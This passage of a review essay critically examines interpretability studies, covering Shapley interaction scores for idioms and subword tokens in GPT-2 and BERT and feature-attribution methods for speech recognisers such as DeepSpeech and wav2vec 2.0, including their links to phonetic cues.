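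Another explanation is that the models have memorised the phrases as sequences. When GPT-2 predicts "leg" after "break a", all three tokens belong to the idiom. A strong interaction between "break" and "a" may then show only that the model recognises the start of a fixed phrase, even if it has not learned that the phrase means "good luck". This would fit the larger differences for nearby predictions, because a nearby token is more likely to belong to the same expression. A test that excluded predictions within the idiom would measure how the complete idiom affects the words after it. The researchers do not report whether they excluded these predictions.

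The missing sign is also a problem because, if an idiom has a meaning beyond its parts, its words depend on each other. Tsai and colleagues kept the sign in their tests on a BERT sentiment classifier, so they could distinguish complementary words, which are meaningful only together, from words whose effects overlap. With a score that is never negative, "break" and "leg" could rank highly because either word is enough to suggest the idiom. Pairwise scores also cannot represent an effect that requires all three words as a single effect, and Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge that scores for larger groups would describe such structures more fully.

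The idiom effect changed less across versions than the syntax result did. In the 2023 version, it was stronger in autoregressive models than in masked ones. In 2024, BERT showed it at all distances, but GPT-2 showed it mainly when the two tokens were further apart and further from the predicted token. In 2025, both models showed it throughout. The evidence supports the claim that both models combine the words of common expressions less additively than other words, but it does not establish which model shows the effect more strongly.

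### Pieces of words

Singhvi and colleagues tested XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked model, on English, German and Turkish. Neighbouring tokens from the same word had lower interactions on average than neighbouring tokens in general. This is the opposite of what we would expect if interactions were stronger wherever tokens form a unit, since pieces of the same word should then interact especially strongly. The result appears in an appendix to the 2024 version, which the 2025 version leaves out. The three languages differ in how they build words, as Turkish adds long chains of endings and German forms long compounds, while English words tend to have fewer parts.

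Singhvi and colleagues suggest that pieces of a word are easy to predict from one another. If "heart" and "ing" make "warm" nearly certain, removing "warm" takes away little information. The words of an idiom are individually common and less predictable, and their meanings change in the phrase.

This explanation is incomplete. Two pieces that can replace each other, like "dull" and "boring", are redundant, and redundancy also raises a score that ignores signs. The score is low only if the model can still predict the word when both pieces are missing, perhaps because the rest of the sentence makes it obvious, or if neither piece affects the prediction much.

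As further evidence, the researchers report that interactions rose with the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. The correlation was positive for all neighbouring tokens and stronger for tokens from the same word. They infer that interactions grow when the model is uncertain. However, the formula alone could produce some of this relation. The denominator is close to 1 if the model gives nearly all the probability to one token, but only 0.1 if it spreads the probability equally over 100 tokens, so the same numerator then gives a score about ten times as high.

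This also affects the idiom results. If idioms tend to occur where the next token is hard to predict, that alone would raise their scores. If they make the next token easier to predict, the published scores would understate their interactions. Matching pairs by the model's uncertainty as well as by distance would separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the idioms themselves.

### Larger models and later studies

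Singhvi and colleagues caution that their specific results for BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) may not apply to the much larger models now in use. They also describe their findings as correlations, which do not show that the interactions cause a model to process a sentence in a particular way. By October 2026, apparently no one had published a direct replication of the syntax or idiom results on these or larger models.

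The closest later study is *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions* (2025). Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues start from the observation that large language models identify metaphors such as "rising crime" well but struggle with tasks that depend on understanding them. They use Shapley interactions to study natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Like the earlier sentiment studies, this one examines a decision about a text, so it cannot confirm how interactions behave when a model predicts the next word.

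Recent research on idioms has mostly used other methods. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) studies how models handle an idiom's two readings, and *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) traces non-compositional meaning inside the network. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026) uses evidence from distributional learning (learning from the contexts in which words occur) to re-examine a hypothesis about decomposability, the extent to which an idiom's meaning can be divided among its words.

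*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses probes to recover dependency links from large language models. Accuracy varies widely by type of link, and the study considers word distance and the frequency of the link type among the possible reasons. Distance also has similar effects on link types that have similar properties in syntactic theory. Singhvi and colleagues' correlations combine all types of link in each cell, so weaker effects could mask a strong one, for example for links between subjects and verbs. Separate correlations for each type would show whether any of them has a stronger relation in GPT-2 than the weak overall one.

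## Attribution maps of speech recognisers and phonetic cues

The studies of GPT-2 and BERT could use tokens as features because text consists of separate symbols. A speech recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, usually 16,000 per second, and a single measurement means nothing on its own. To explain a speech recogniser, a researcher first has to decide what to use as features.

### From sound to features

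Most recognisers cut the recording into short overlapping frames. In a common setup, each frame lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10. The software then measures the energy of each frame in a set of frequency bands, often 80, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The result is a mel spectrogram, a grid with time on one axis and frequency on the other. With 80 bands, one second of speech gives about 100 frames of 80 values each, or 8,000 values.

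Phoneticians can recognise many sounds in a spectrogram. A vowel has several strong horizontal bands called formants, which are resonances of the mouth and throat. The first formant (F1) depends mainly on the height of the tongue and the second (F2) on how far forward it is. An s appears as a patch of high-frequency noise. A t appears as a near-silent gap (the closure) followed by a short burst of energy (the release).

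Some recognisers convert each frame's energies into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). If Eₘ is the energy in band m and there are M bands, coefficient k is, apart from scaling,

cₖ = Σₘ log(Eₘ) × cos(πk(m − ½) / M)

Low-order coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, such as the balance between low and high frequencies, and higher-order ones describe finer ripples. Every coefficient depends on all the bands, so a high score for the twentieth coefficient cannot be traced to any particular frequency.

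### Three maps of DeepSpeech

*Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone and colleagues, 2022) applied three attribution methods to DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser, using 360 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice speech collection. At each step, DeepSpeech's LSTM network takes as input the current frame, the nine before it and the nine after it. Each frame has 26 MFCCs, so the input is a 19 × 26 grid of 494 features. The network outputs a probability for each of 28 characters, and a separate language model turns these probabilities into text. The attributions explain only the LSTM network's choice of character.

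A saliency map is the simplest gradient method. The score of coefficient k in frame j for character c is

Aⱼₖ = |∂S_c(x) / ∂xⱼₖ|

where S_c is the network's output for that character. The score measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the coefficient. Because of the absolute value, it does not distinguish evidence for the character from evidence against it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output S_c and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its relevance R among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If z_vu is the contribution of unit u to unit v (its activation times the connecting weight) and z_v is the total input to v, the usual rule is

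R_u = Σ over all v of [ z_vu / (z_v + ε × sign(z_v)) ] × R_v

A unit with a relevance of 2 that received contributions of 3 and −1 therefore passes back about 3 and −1. When contributions nearly cancel, z_v is close to 0, and the small constant ε keeps the shares from becoming very large. Markert and colleagues print a version that multiplies z_v by 1 + ε, which would not have this effect. They adapted an existing software library, so the mistake may be only in the printed formula. The rule also covers only weighted sums, but an LSTM multiplies its gates by new content, and the paper does not explain how LRP divides relevance between the gates and the content.

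The third method estimates Shapley values by sampling. It replaces missing coefficients with their median values in frames that correspond to letters. The three methods put importance in different places:

| Method | Frames in the window | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Mostly 9 to 14 | The lowest and some of the highest |
| LRP | Mostly 9 to 14 | Mostly the first ten |
| Sampled Shapley values | Evenly spread | Evenly spread |

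Saliency maps and LRP may disagree because MFCCs differ in scale. If a low coefficient has a value of 20 and a slope of 0.01, and a high one has a value of 0.5 and a slope of 0.1, the saliency map ranks the high coefficient first because its slope is ten times as large. In simple networks, LRP roughly multiplies slope by value, which gives 0.2 for the low coefficient and 0.05 for the high one. Low MFCCs usually have larger values than high ones unless the software rescales them, so both maps could be right about the same network.

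Markert and colleagues suggest that the first eight frames matter little because the LSTM already has them in memory. The maps cannot confirm this, because they score only the current window. An earlier sound gets no score for any effect it has on the prediction through the network's memory.

The researchers attribute the even spread of the Shapley values to the median replacements and the large number of features, which makes each score smaller. But the number of features cannot explain why the scores are so similar. If the 494 features together raise a letter's probability by 0.9, the average score is 0.9/494 = 0.0018, but ten features could still account for nearly all of the total. Redundancy is a more likely reason, because neighbouring frames contain similar information and Shapley values give equal credit to features that can replace one another. A nearly flat map may therefore be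 accurate.

Sampling error may also hide real differences. If a coefficient's contribution typically varies by 0.02 from one random order to the next, averaging over 100 orders leaves an error of about 0.002, which is larger than the average score. The paper does not report the number of orders.

The Shapley maps did distinguish letters from spaces, but the researchers think this may be because they calculated the medians only from frames with letters. The scores for a space then reflect how a pause differs from speech, while the scores for a letter reflect how one speech sound differs from a typical one.

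Markert and colleagues had no independent record of which features DeepSpeech relied on, so they could not show that LRP is more accurate than other methods. They slightly prefer it because it is fast and detailed.

An attribution map can show how much surrounding sound affects a prediction. DeepSpeech takes a frame every 20 ms by default, so its window covers almost 0.4 seconds, enough for about five speech sounds. High scores far from the centre of the window would be evidence that the network uses neighbouring sounds.

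The saliency map for DeepSpeech cannot show whether the model uses formants or bursts. One caption describes the map as highest at "low and high frequencies", but the axis shows cepstral coefficients, not frequencies. The model also outputs letters, and one letter can stand for different phonemes, as c does in "cat" and "city". Without marked boundaries between sounds, a researcher cannot tell which phone a high score belongs to.

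### Phonemes with known boundaries

TIMIT is a collection of read American English in which linguists marked where each sound begins and ends. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, used it to test LIME on a recogniser that outputs phonemes instead of letters. They silenced random segments of a recording and checked whether the recogniser still produced a given phoneme. LIME then fitted a linear model to these yes-or-no results:

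g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

Here xᵢ is 1 if segment i is intact and 0 if it is silent, and the weight wᵢ is the segment's score. Altered recordings that were more similar to the original counted more in the fit.

An explanation passed the test if its highest-ranked segments included the one where the speaker produced the phoneme. Basic LIME silenced segments anywhere in the recording, while LIME-WS silenced only those within a short window that moved along it. LIME-TS used the same kind of window but replaced the linguists' segments with 70 ms slices.

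| Method | Correct segment ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LIME-WS | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| LIME-TS | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Random ranking for LIME-TS | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Wu and colleagues call LIME-TS the most reliable, but they acknowledge that its test was easier. A phoneme often overlaps two slices, and finding either one counts as a success. This rule helps a nearly correct explanation much more than a random ranking, which gains only slightly. A slice that contains the end of one sound and the start of the next counts as correct for both, so LIME-TS can pass by finding a neighbouring sound. The increase from 0.49 to 0.86 may therefore be due as much to the slices as to the quality of the explanations.

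All 630 speakers also read the same sentence, so the test covers only a few dozen phonemes, each always in the same context. Basic LIME ranked the correct segment first more often for men (0.42) than for women (0.35). Wu and colleagues link this to the training data, in which 70 per cent of the speakers were men.

The boundaries mark where a speaker produced a sound, but the recogniser may use evidence for that sound from outside them. Neighbouring sounds overlap, so the s of "soon" already contains information about the vowel. If a recogniser used this information to identify the vowel, an accurate explanation would rank the s highly, but the test could count that as a mistake.

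### SPES, step by step

Scoring whole segments also cannot show which frequencies matter. In *SPES*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that scores each element of a spectrogram, meaning one frequency band in one frame. They designed it for autoregressive recognisers, which predict each token from the audio and the previous tokens.

SPES first groups neighbouring elements with similar energy into patches, so that a patch can follow the outline of a formant. It does this three times, with about 400, 500 and 600 patches per second. A three-second recording has 24,000 elements, so the average patch contains between 13 and 20. For recordings longer than 7.5 seconds, the number of patches stays fixed, because more patches would require too many runs of the model.

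Next, SPES masks each patch with a probability of 0.5, runs the recogniser and repeats this 20,000 times. It sets masked elements to 0, which is the average energy of the normalised recording. The recogniser's training also included such masks, through SpecAugment, which hides parts of spectrograms to make models more robust.

For each run i, SPES measures how far the masks changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart:

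rᵢ = KL(original probabilities, probabilities with masks)

The score of an element is the average rᵢ over the runs in which SPES masked it:

score = Σᵢ rᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 − Mᵢ)

Mᵢ is 0 if the element was masked in run i and 1 otherwise. In a separate set of 2,000 runs, SPES replaces the embeddings of earlier tokens with zeros to score the text produced so far. It then puts the audio and text scores on a common scale from 0 to 1.

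The KL divergence is never negative, so a high score shows that a region affects the prediction but not whether it supports the chosen token. Masking a region that favoured a competing word would also change the probabilities. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) uses contrastive explanations to identify the features that lead a model to produce one word instead of another.

To test SPES, Fucci and colleagues removed the highest-scoring elements in steps of 5 per cent and tracked the recogniser's word error rate. On a summary measure where higher is better, SPES scored 92.5, compared with 71.4 for masking single elements and 65.0 for Bubble Noise, an earlier method that hides most of the spectrogram with noise. Replacing the shaped patches with a fixed grid lowered the score only to 90.7, so using patches instead of single elements seems to matter far more than fitting their shapes to the sound.

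### Vowels, fricatives and plosives

In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) used SPES to compare a recogniser's scores with known phonetic cues. The recogniser had 113 million parameters and a Conformer encoder, which combines attention with convolution. They tested it on 3,150 TIMIT recordings and analysed the 2,191 that it transcribed without errors.

They combined the maps of a word's tokens by taking the highest score for each element, then kept the top 3 per cent of elements. Time coverage is the percentage of a sound's frames that contain at least one of these elements. Spectral match is the percentage of cases in which a cue's measured frequency falls on one of these elements.

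The cues for vowels were the first four formants. For fricatives such as s and f, the cue was the frequency with the most energy at the midpoint. For plosives such as p and t, it was the frequency with the most energy at the start of the release. The table gives average spectral matches, with fricatives and plosives divided into groups with clear and less clear cues:

| Cue | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
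| Vowels, F1 | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| Vowels, F2 | 73.7 | 72.4 |
| Vowels, F3 | 46.5 | 47.2 |
| Vowels, F4 | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| Sibilants (s, z, sh, zh) | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Other fricatives (f, v and both th sounds) | 21.4 | 16.0 |
| Releases of t, d, k and g | 68.2 | 73.8 |
| Releases of p and b | 34.9 | 35.3 |

The higher matches for F1 and F2 are consistent with human perception, since listeners identify vowels mainly by these two formants. Open vowels had the closest match. For the vowel of "cat", F1 matched in 96.5 per cent of cases for men and F2 in 97.1 per cent. Close vowels, such as the one in "see", had much lower matches.

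Sibilants have concentrated noise, while f and th have no clear spectral peak, which may explain their low matches. The timing results are similar, with coverage close to 100 per cent for vowels, above the whole-word average for sibilants, and mostly below it for the other fricatives. Plosive releases had a median coverage of 100 per cent, while closures, which are often silent, had less, as expected.

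These percentages should be compared with chance, which is well above 3 per cent. In a three-second recording, the top 3 per cent is 720 elements. If they all fall within a word lasting 0.3 seconds, they fill 30 per cent of that word's part of the map, so a frequency picked at random would match about 30 per cent of the time. By this rough standard, the results for F1, F2 and sibilants are well above chance, but the result for F4 is not. High time coverage is also easier to reach than it sounds, because a frame counts as covered if any one of its 80 bands is in the top 3 per cent.

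Energy is another possible explanation. Formants and noise peaks are where a sound has the most energy, and SPES replaces masked elements with the average. Masking a peak therefore changes the input more than masking an element close to the average. A recogniser that responded more to larger changes would also produce high scores at strong peaks and low scores for fricatives without such peaks. Comparing formants with equally energetic regions that are not phonetic cues would help separate these explanations.

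The maps also explain the words the recogniser outputs, not individual phonemes, so a high score on a vowel may mean that the recogniser used that sound to identify the vowel itself or the consonants beside it. A vowel can help identify neighbouring consonants because formants shift as the mouth moves towards a consonant, a role that Fucci and colleagues mention. They excluded recordings that the recogniser transcribed with errors, so the results describe how it handles sounds in sentences that are relatively easy for it.

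### Scoring whole words

For tasks that depend on meaning, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, scored the audio of each word. They silenced one word at a time to calculate leave-one-out scores for the probability of the predicted class. One of their models identifies the action, object and location in a spoken command. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", the scores were:

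| Prediction | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

The word we would expect scores highest in each row. The scores for the location add up to 1.415, but a probability cannot fall by more than 1, so the words do not contribute separately and the model needs at least some of them together. For the action, "the" scores slightly higher than "turn", perhaps because silencing "the" damages the end of "up" or creates an unnatural gap.

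Pastor and colleagues then silenced the highest-scoring words and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. For actions, the drop was 0.619, compared with 0.294 when they chose words at random. For a model that recognises emotions, it was 0.508, compared with 0.273. Keeping only the highest-scoring words lowered the probability by 0.158 for actions but by 0.311 for emotions, which suggests evidence about emotion is spread more widely over a recording.

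### What silence means to a model

Models learn to interpret silence as a sound, so it isn't a neutral replacement for masked audio. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, tested this on three general audio classifiers with 1,100 short recordings. When they silenced entire recordings, one classifier predicted "Silence" with an average confidence of 0.61. The same classifier's most common top prediction was "Mains hum" when they held each frequency at its average level, and "White noise" when they used random noise.

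They also masked parts of each recording and compared the resulting outputs with a straight line from the fully masked output to the original output. Between 41 and 77 per cent of the movement was at right angles to this line, and a score for a single class cannot measure that part. Some of it probably comes from the recordings rather than the masks. If a clip contains music and a barking dog, keeping only the bark should move the output in a different direction from keeping only the music.

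García-Peguinho and colleagues warn that faithfulness tests give higher scores to methods that replace removed audio in the same way as the test. Pastor and colleagues use silence in both their method and their test. SPES and its deletion test both set elements to 0, while Bubble Noise uses noise, so part of SPES's advantage may come from matching the test. The 2026 study used classifiers that were not speech recognisers, but the problem could be similar in a recogniser, for which silence is evidence of a pause between words.

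### How well explanations agree

A method that gives a different answer each time cannot reveal much about phonetics. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained nine versions of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that reads the raw waveform, on each of several tasks. The versions differed only in their random seeds, and all were at least 99 per cent accurate. For each pair of versions, the researchers calculated the share of the top 20 per cent of features that both had in common:

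agreement = shared top features / number of top features

Random scores would give an agreement of about 0.2. With the smallest features, agreement was mostly below 0.6, and LIME was barely above chance. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its agreement stayed below 0.5 for most tasks. Its highest median agreement was about 0.7, for identifying the speaker's gender from the output of wav2vec's first layers.

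Averaging the scores over each word did not help. Even for spoken commands, where a few words determine the answer, agreement never exceeded 0.6. When Shen and colleagues silenced whole words, agreement rose much higher for commands, though less for the location than for the action and object. Agreement remained unreliable for identifying speakers or their gender, probably because the evidence is spread over the whole recording.

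The test assumes that all nine versions use the same features. Their outputs agreed almost perfectly overall, but only moderately on recordings that at least one version got wrong. Some of the disagreement between the LIME results may therefore reflect real differences between the models. Repeating LIME on one model would show how much comes from LIME's random sampling.

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, measured a different kind of reliability by making small changes to the recording and comparing the explanations before and after. On Whisper-large-v3, a widely used recogniser, they report stability scores of 0.60 for LIME, 0.62 for SHAP and 0.63 for integrated gradients. Their own method, based on attention weights, scored 0.78. It also matched the known positions of words better, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the others. They rescaled all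 the results to between 0 and 1, so the scores can be used to rank the methods but are not percentages of agreement.

Explanations based on attention can be stable but incomplete. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared cross-attention, which links output words to the audio, with feature attribution scores. Cross-attention captured only about half of the input's relevance. Even for the encoder's output, which cross-attention takes as direct input, it captured at most 52 to 75 per cent of the relevance, depending on the model.

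A more direct check is to change the features that an explanation picks out and see whether the prediction changes. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a study of speech translation, reports that hiding the top 1 to 20 per cent of spectrogram features reversed the predicted gender in 37 to 47 per cent of examples. Those features clearly influence many predictions, but hiding them did not change the predicted gender in more than half of the examples.

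### Frames, phones and words

Silencing a whole word gives more consistent results than averaging the scores of its frames because the frames can be redundant, like "dull" and "boring". Suppose a vowel lasts ten frames and any one of them is enough to recognise it. Each frame then has a leave-one-out score of 0, and so do their sum and average. Removing the whole vowel makes the recogniser fail, so the vowel as a unit scores 1. Shapley values would give each frame 1/10, which adds up to 1, but with real recordings sampling error easily obscures such small scores.

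Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, look instead for a minimal set of frames that is enough to produce the transcription. In the vowel example, such a set would contain only one of the ten frames, although all ten are equally informative. The explanation would be correct, but a phonetician could easily misread it as evidence that the recogniser relies on one brief moment of the vowel.

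Phones match the units of phonetics better, but researchers must also choose how to combine frame scores into phone scores. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, averages the scores within each phone. If a vowel has 12 frames that score 0.5 each and a burst has two that score 1, the burst has the higher average (1 vs. 0.5) but the vowel has the higher sum (6 vs. 2). The average measures evidence per frame and the sum measures total evidence, so they can support opposite conclusions about whether a model relies more on vowels or consonants.

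Word scores are the easiest to interpret and, for spoken commands, the most consistent. However, a high score for "heat" could come from its vowel, its final t or the model's recognition of the whole word. Phone scores narrow this down, but they measure each sound's contribution separately, even when the recogniser relies on a vowel and its neighbouring consonant together.

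## Interactions between neighbouring speech sounds

Singhvi and colleagues extended their study of GPT-2 and BERT to speech. They measured interactions between neighbouring slices of audio to find out whether a speech recogniser combines a vowel with the consonant beside it.

### The phonetic prediction

Singhvi and colleagues expected stronger interactions where a consonant meets a vowel than where two consonants meet. Vowels form a continuum, so a speaker can glide from the vowel of "see" towards the one in "say", but there is no similar glide from p to k. Neighbouring consonants shift a vowel along this continuum, and a listener who knows the consonants can allow for the shift. The researchers argue that consonants are easier than vowels to understand in isolation.

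A 1984 study by Brad Rakerd found that listeners perceive vowels "more linguistically" between consonants than alone. *Memory for isolated vowels and for vowels in a consonantal context* (1983) reports the same result from a comparison of isolated vowels with vowels between two d's. *Identification of vowels in "vowelless" syllables* discusses a 1976 experiment by Strange and colleagues in which listeners misidentified about three times as many isolated vowels as vowels between consonants. However, *Perceiving vowels in isolation and in consonantal context* reports two experiments with synthetic speech that did not reproduce this advantage, probably because the sounds were unnatural.

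These experiments compare vowels with other vowels, so they do not show that consonants need less context. Listeners also use vowels to identify consonants. Rounding the lips for a following vowel makes an s sound more like sh. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) notes that listeners compensate by hearing ambiguous sounds as s more often before rounded vowels. An interaction score is for a pair of sounds, so a high score between a consonant and a vowel could mean that the model uses the vowel to identify the consonant or the consonant to identify the vowel.

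### Design and results

Singhvi and colleagues used wav2vec2-base-960h, a version of wav2vec 2.0 that transcribes English. They took 198 recordings from Common Voice, about 20 minutes in total, and used a program called the Montreal Forced Aligner to estimate where each phoneme begins and ends. They replaced removed audio with silence and calculated their normalised STII for consecutive acoustic features. For a boundary at time t_b, they combined the scores within a window:

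r̄_δ = Σ from t₁ = t_b − δ to t_b + δ of STII(p_t₁, p_t₂)

Here p_t₁ and p_t₂ are consecutive features and δ is the width of the window on each side of the boundary. The formula is a sum, but the text describes an average, which would require dividing by the number of pairs. The paper does not state how much audio each feature covers. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, 2024) explains that wav2vec 2.0 converts audio into 25 ms frames, with a new frame every 20 ms. If the features are these frames, a window with δ = 0.04 seconds contains about four pairs and one with δ = 0.1 seconds contains about ten, so sums would grow steeply with the width of the window. The published values stay roughly between 0.03 and 0.05 at all widths, which suggests that they are averages.

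Interactions were stronger around consonant-vowel boundaries than around consonant-consonant boundaries. Singhvi and colleagues call the difference significant and plot confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which recalculates the averages on random resamples of the data. They do not give numerical values for the averages or intervals, or say whether they resampled individual boundaries or whole recordings. Boundaries from the same recording share a speaker and a microphone, so resampling them individually could make the intervals too narrow.

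They also calculated an average for each consonant, using δ = 0.1. These averages ranged from about 0.028 to 0.040 and tended to be higher for consonants made with a more open vocal tract. Stops such as p, which block the air completely, were generally at the low end, and approximants such as the y in "yes", which are almost vowels, were at the high end. Voiced consonants, in which the vocal folds vibrate, usually had higher averages than their unvoiced counterparts, as with b and p or v and f.

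The paper lists two exceptions to the voicing pattern: s and z had similar scores, and g was an outlier with a very high score. But a high score for g fits the voicing pattern unless k scored even higher. It clearly breaks the other pattern, because g is a stop. In the 2024 version of the study, for which Singhvi and colleagues used a different aligner, the exception was w, an approximant with an unusually low score. The difference between the two types of boundary appeared in both versions, whereas the syntax result reversed. The scores of individual consonants are less reliable, especially for rare sounds such as the zh of "measure", which may occur only a few times in 20 minutes of speech.

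### Most pairs do not cross the boundary

Only one of the ten or so pairs in the widest window has a frame on each side of the boundary. The others lie within a single sound or reach into the next one. The average therefore mostly describes interactions within sounds.

This alone could produce the main result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two neighbouring frames have an interaction of 0.05 within a vowel and 0.03 everywhere else, including across boundaries. If a window has four pairs in a consonant, one across the boundary and five in a vowel, the average is

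(4 × 0.03 + 0.03 + 5 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.04

The average is 0.03 for two consonants and higher at a consonant-vowel boundary, although the pair that crosses this boundary interacts no more than the pair that crosses a boundary between two consonants.

Frames within a vowel could interact strongly because they are redundant, like "dull" and "boring". Singhvi and colleagues' score ignores the sign, so it would count this redundancy as a strong interaction, even though a recogniser with redundant vowel frames needs the consonant less. In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) similarly avoid removing single frames because neighbouring frames reveal much of what a missing one contained.

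The scores in the consonant chart may also reflect neighbouring sounds. W and y almost always come before a vowel in English, while s and t often stand next to other consonants, as in "st" and "ts". If windows that contain vowels score higher for any reason, w and y will score higher too, whatever their own properties.

Errors in the boundaries are less of a concern. A 20 ms error shifts the window by a whole frame, but random errors would mix the two groups and make the difference smaller. Errors could create a difference only if the aligner consistently placed one type of boundary too early or too late.

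### Loudness and silence

Vowels are louder than most consonants, so replacing them with silence changes the input more. To see how this affects interactions, suppose a model's output is the product of the loudness of two frames. With silence as the baseline, their interaction equals that product. If vowel frames have a loudness of 1 and consonant frames 0.3, the interaction is 0.3 for a consonant and a vowel but 0.09 for two consonants. This model reproduces the main result without recognising any speech sounds.

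Loudness also predicts much of the consonant chart. Approximants are usually louder than stops, and voicing adds energy. Stops are an extreme case because their closure is often nearly silent already, so replacing it with silence changes almost nothing. The 2024 version describes the more closed consonants as much quieter than vowels, but neither version controls for loudness.

Replacing frames with silence also makes the recordings very unnatural. In standard STII, the context for a pair contains a third of the other features on average. The recordings last about six seconds, or 300 frames, so the recogniser would typically receive about 100 scattered frames with silence between them. The interactions would measure its response to fragments rather than to normal speech.

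### What the model predicts

The paper describes the model as trained "to predict the next sound in a recording" and measures the interaction of two features when the model predicts the feature that follows them. This does not match how the model was trained. PyTorch's documentation page *WAV2VEC2_ASR_BASE_960H* lists two training stages, first on 960 hours of audio without transcripts and then on the same audio with transcripts.

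*Automatic recognition of suprasegmentals in speech* (2021) explains that in the first stage, the software hides stretches of frames, and the network must pick the correct representation of each hidden frame from a set that includes wrong ones. The network can use the audio on both sides of the gap, so the task resembles BERT's more than GPT-2's. In the second stage, the network learns to turn frames into letters. Its training objective, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), lets it output a letter or a blank for each frame, and the software merges these outputs into text.

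The finished model therefore does not predict upcoming sounds. If Singhvi and colleagues used its output at the third frame, the model also received that frame's audio, except when the sampling silenced it. Their scores would then measure how two earlier frames affect the transcription of a sound that is usually present in the recording or partly recoverable from its neighbours. The model outputs a letter or a blank, so the scores are only indirect evidence about how it identifies phonemes.

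The recordings also differ from the model's training data. Facebook's *Wav2Vec2-Base-960h* was trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, and its reported word error rates on two LibriSpeech test sets are 3.4 and 8.6 per cent. Singhvi and colleagues took their sample from Common Voice, which contains volunteers' recordings from around the world, and do not report how accurately the model transcribed it.

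### Controls

Using only consecutive features kept the time between them constant, and the researchers checked several window widths. They did not control for loudness, redundancy or neighbouring sounds, and did not test an untrained network. The following comparisons would help to separate these explanations:

| Possible cause of high scores near vowels | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| The model uses the consonant to interpret the vowel | The same vowel recording after its original consonant and after a different one |
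| Silencing loud frames changes the input more | Pairs with equal energy, or replacement with noise as loud as the original |
| Frames within a vowel are redundant | Signed scores, with pairs across the boundary kept separate |
| Some consonants usually stand next to vowels | Consonants in identical surroundings, such as "aba" and "awa" |
| The network combines any neighbouring frames nonlinearly | The same network before training |

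Coarticulation could still be part of the explanation. But loudness and redundancy predict the same result, so coarticulation is a poor test of an interaction measure until these comparisons have ruled them out.

### Identical sounds in different contexts

Experiments with controlled sounds avoid several of these problems. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema tested the same model as Singhvi and colleagues with synthetic sounds that changed from l to r in small steps numbered 0 to 10, placed after different consonants. English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr". The model treated the sounds as r from step 4 after t, but only from step 6 after s. It therefore treated the same sound, at step 5, as r after t and as l after s.

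The difference between l and r came from the preceding consonant, not from the loudness of the ambiguous sound. The bias began at about the fourth transformer layer. It was weaker in a model trained without transcripts, and absent from an untrained network and one trained on non-speech sounds. The experiment used only two synthetic voices and one pair of consonants, but its controls link the effect to training on speech.

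This is evidence that the model uses context, but not necessarily that it combines sounds nonlinearly. If t always added the same amount to the score for r, and s to the score for l, the switching point would move in the same way without any interaction in the scores. The effect also depends on which sequences English allows, rather than on coarticulation.

Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, studied a change closer to coarticulation. Speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan", because the lips close early for the p. In its final layers, wav2vec 2.0 shifted from representing the m it received to representing the intended n. Interventions on the model's internal processing suggested that it relied on minimal cues from the neighbouring sounds. Context therefore matters for these two consonants,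 contrary to the idea that consonants can be understood alone.

Results for Mandarin tones are less encouraging. Tone 3 starts low, but after a tone that ends high it starts higher and resembles tone 4. Human listeners correct for this by hearing ambiguous syllables as tone 3 more often. Kirby and colleagues created about 192,000 test sounds from 40 speakers, with 14 steps between the two tones. When they compared the models' internal vectors, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained only on audio showed no such correction, and a version also trained on transcripts showed small shifts in a pattern unlike that of human listeners. Classifiers trained on the vectors showed some correction for both models, but handled isolated syllables very differently from people.

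Kirby and colleagues conclude that including context in a representation is not the same as compensating for it. An interaction score does not show whether a model compensates for context, because two sounds may jointly affect the output even if the model does not use one to correct its interpretation of the other.

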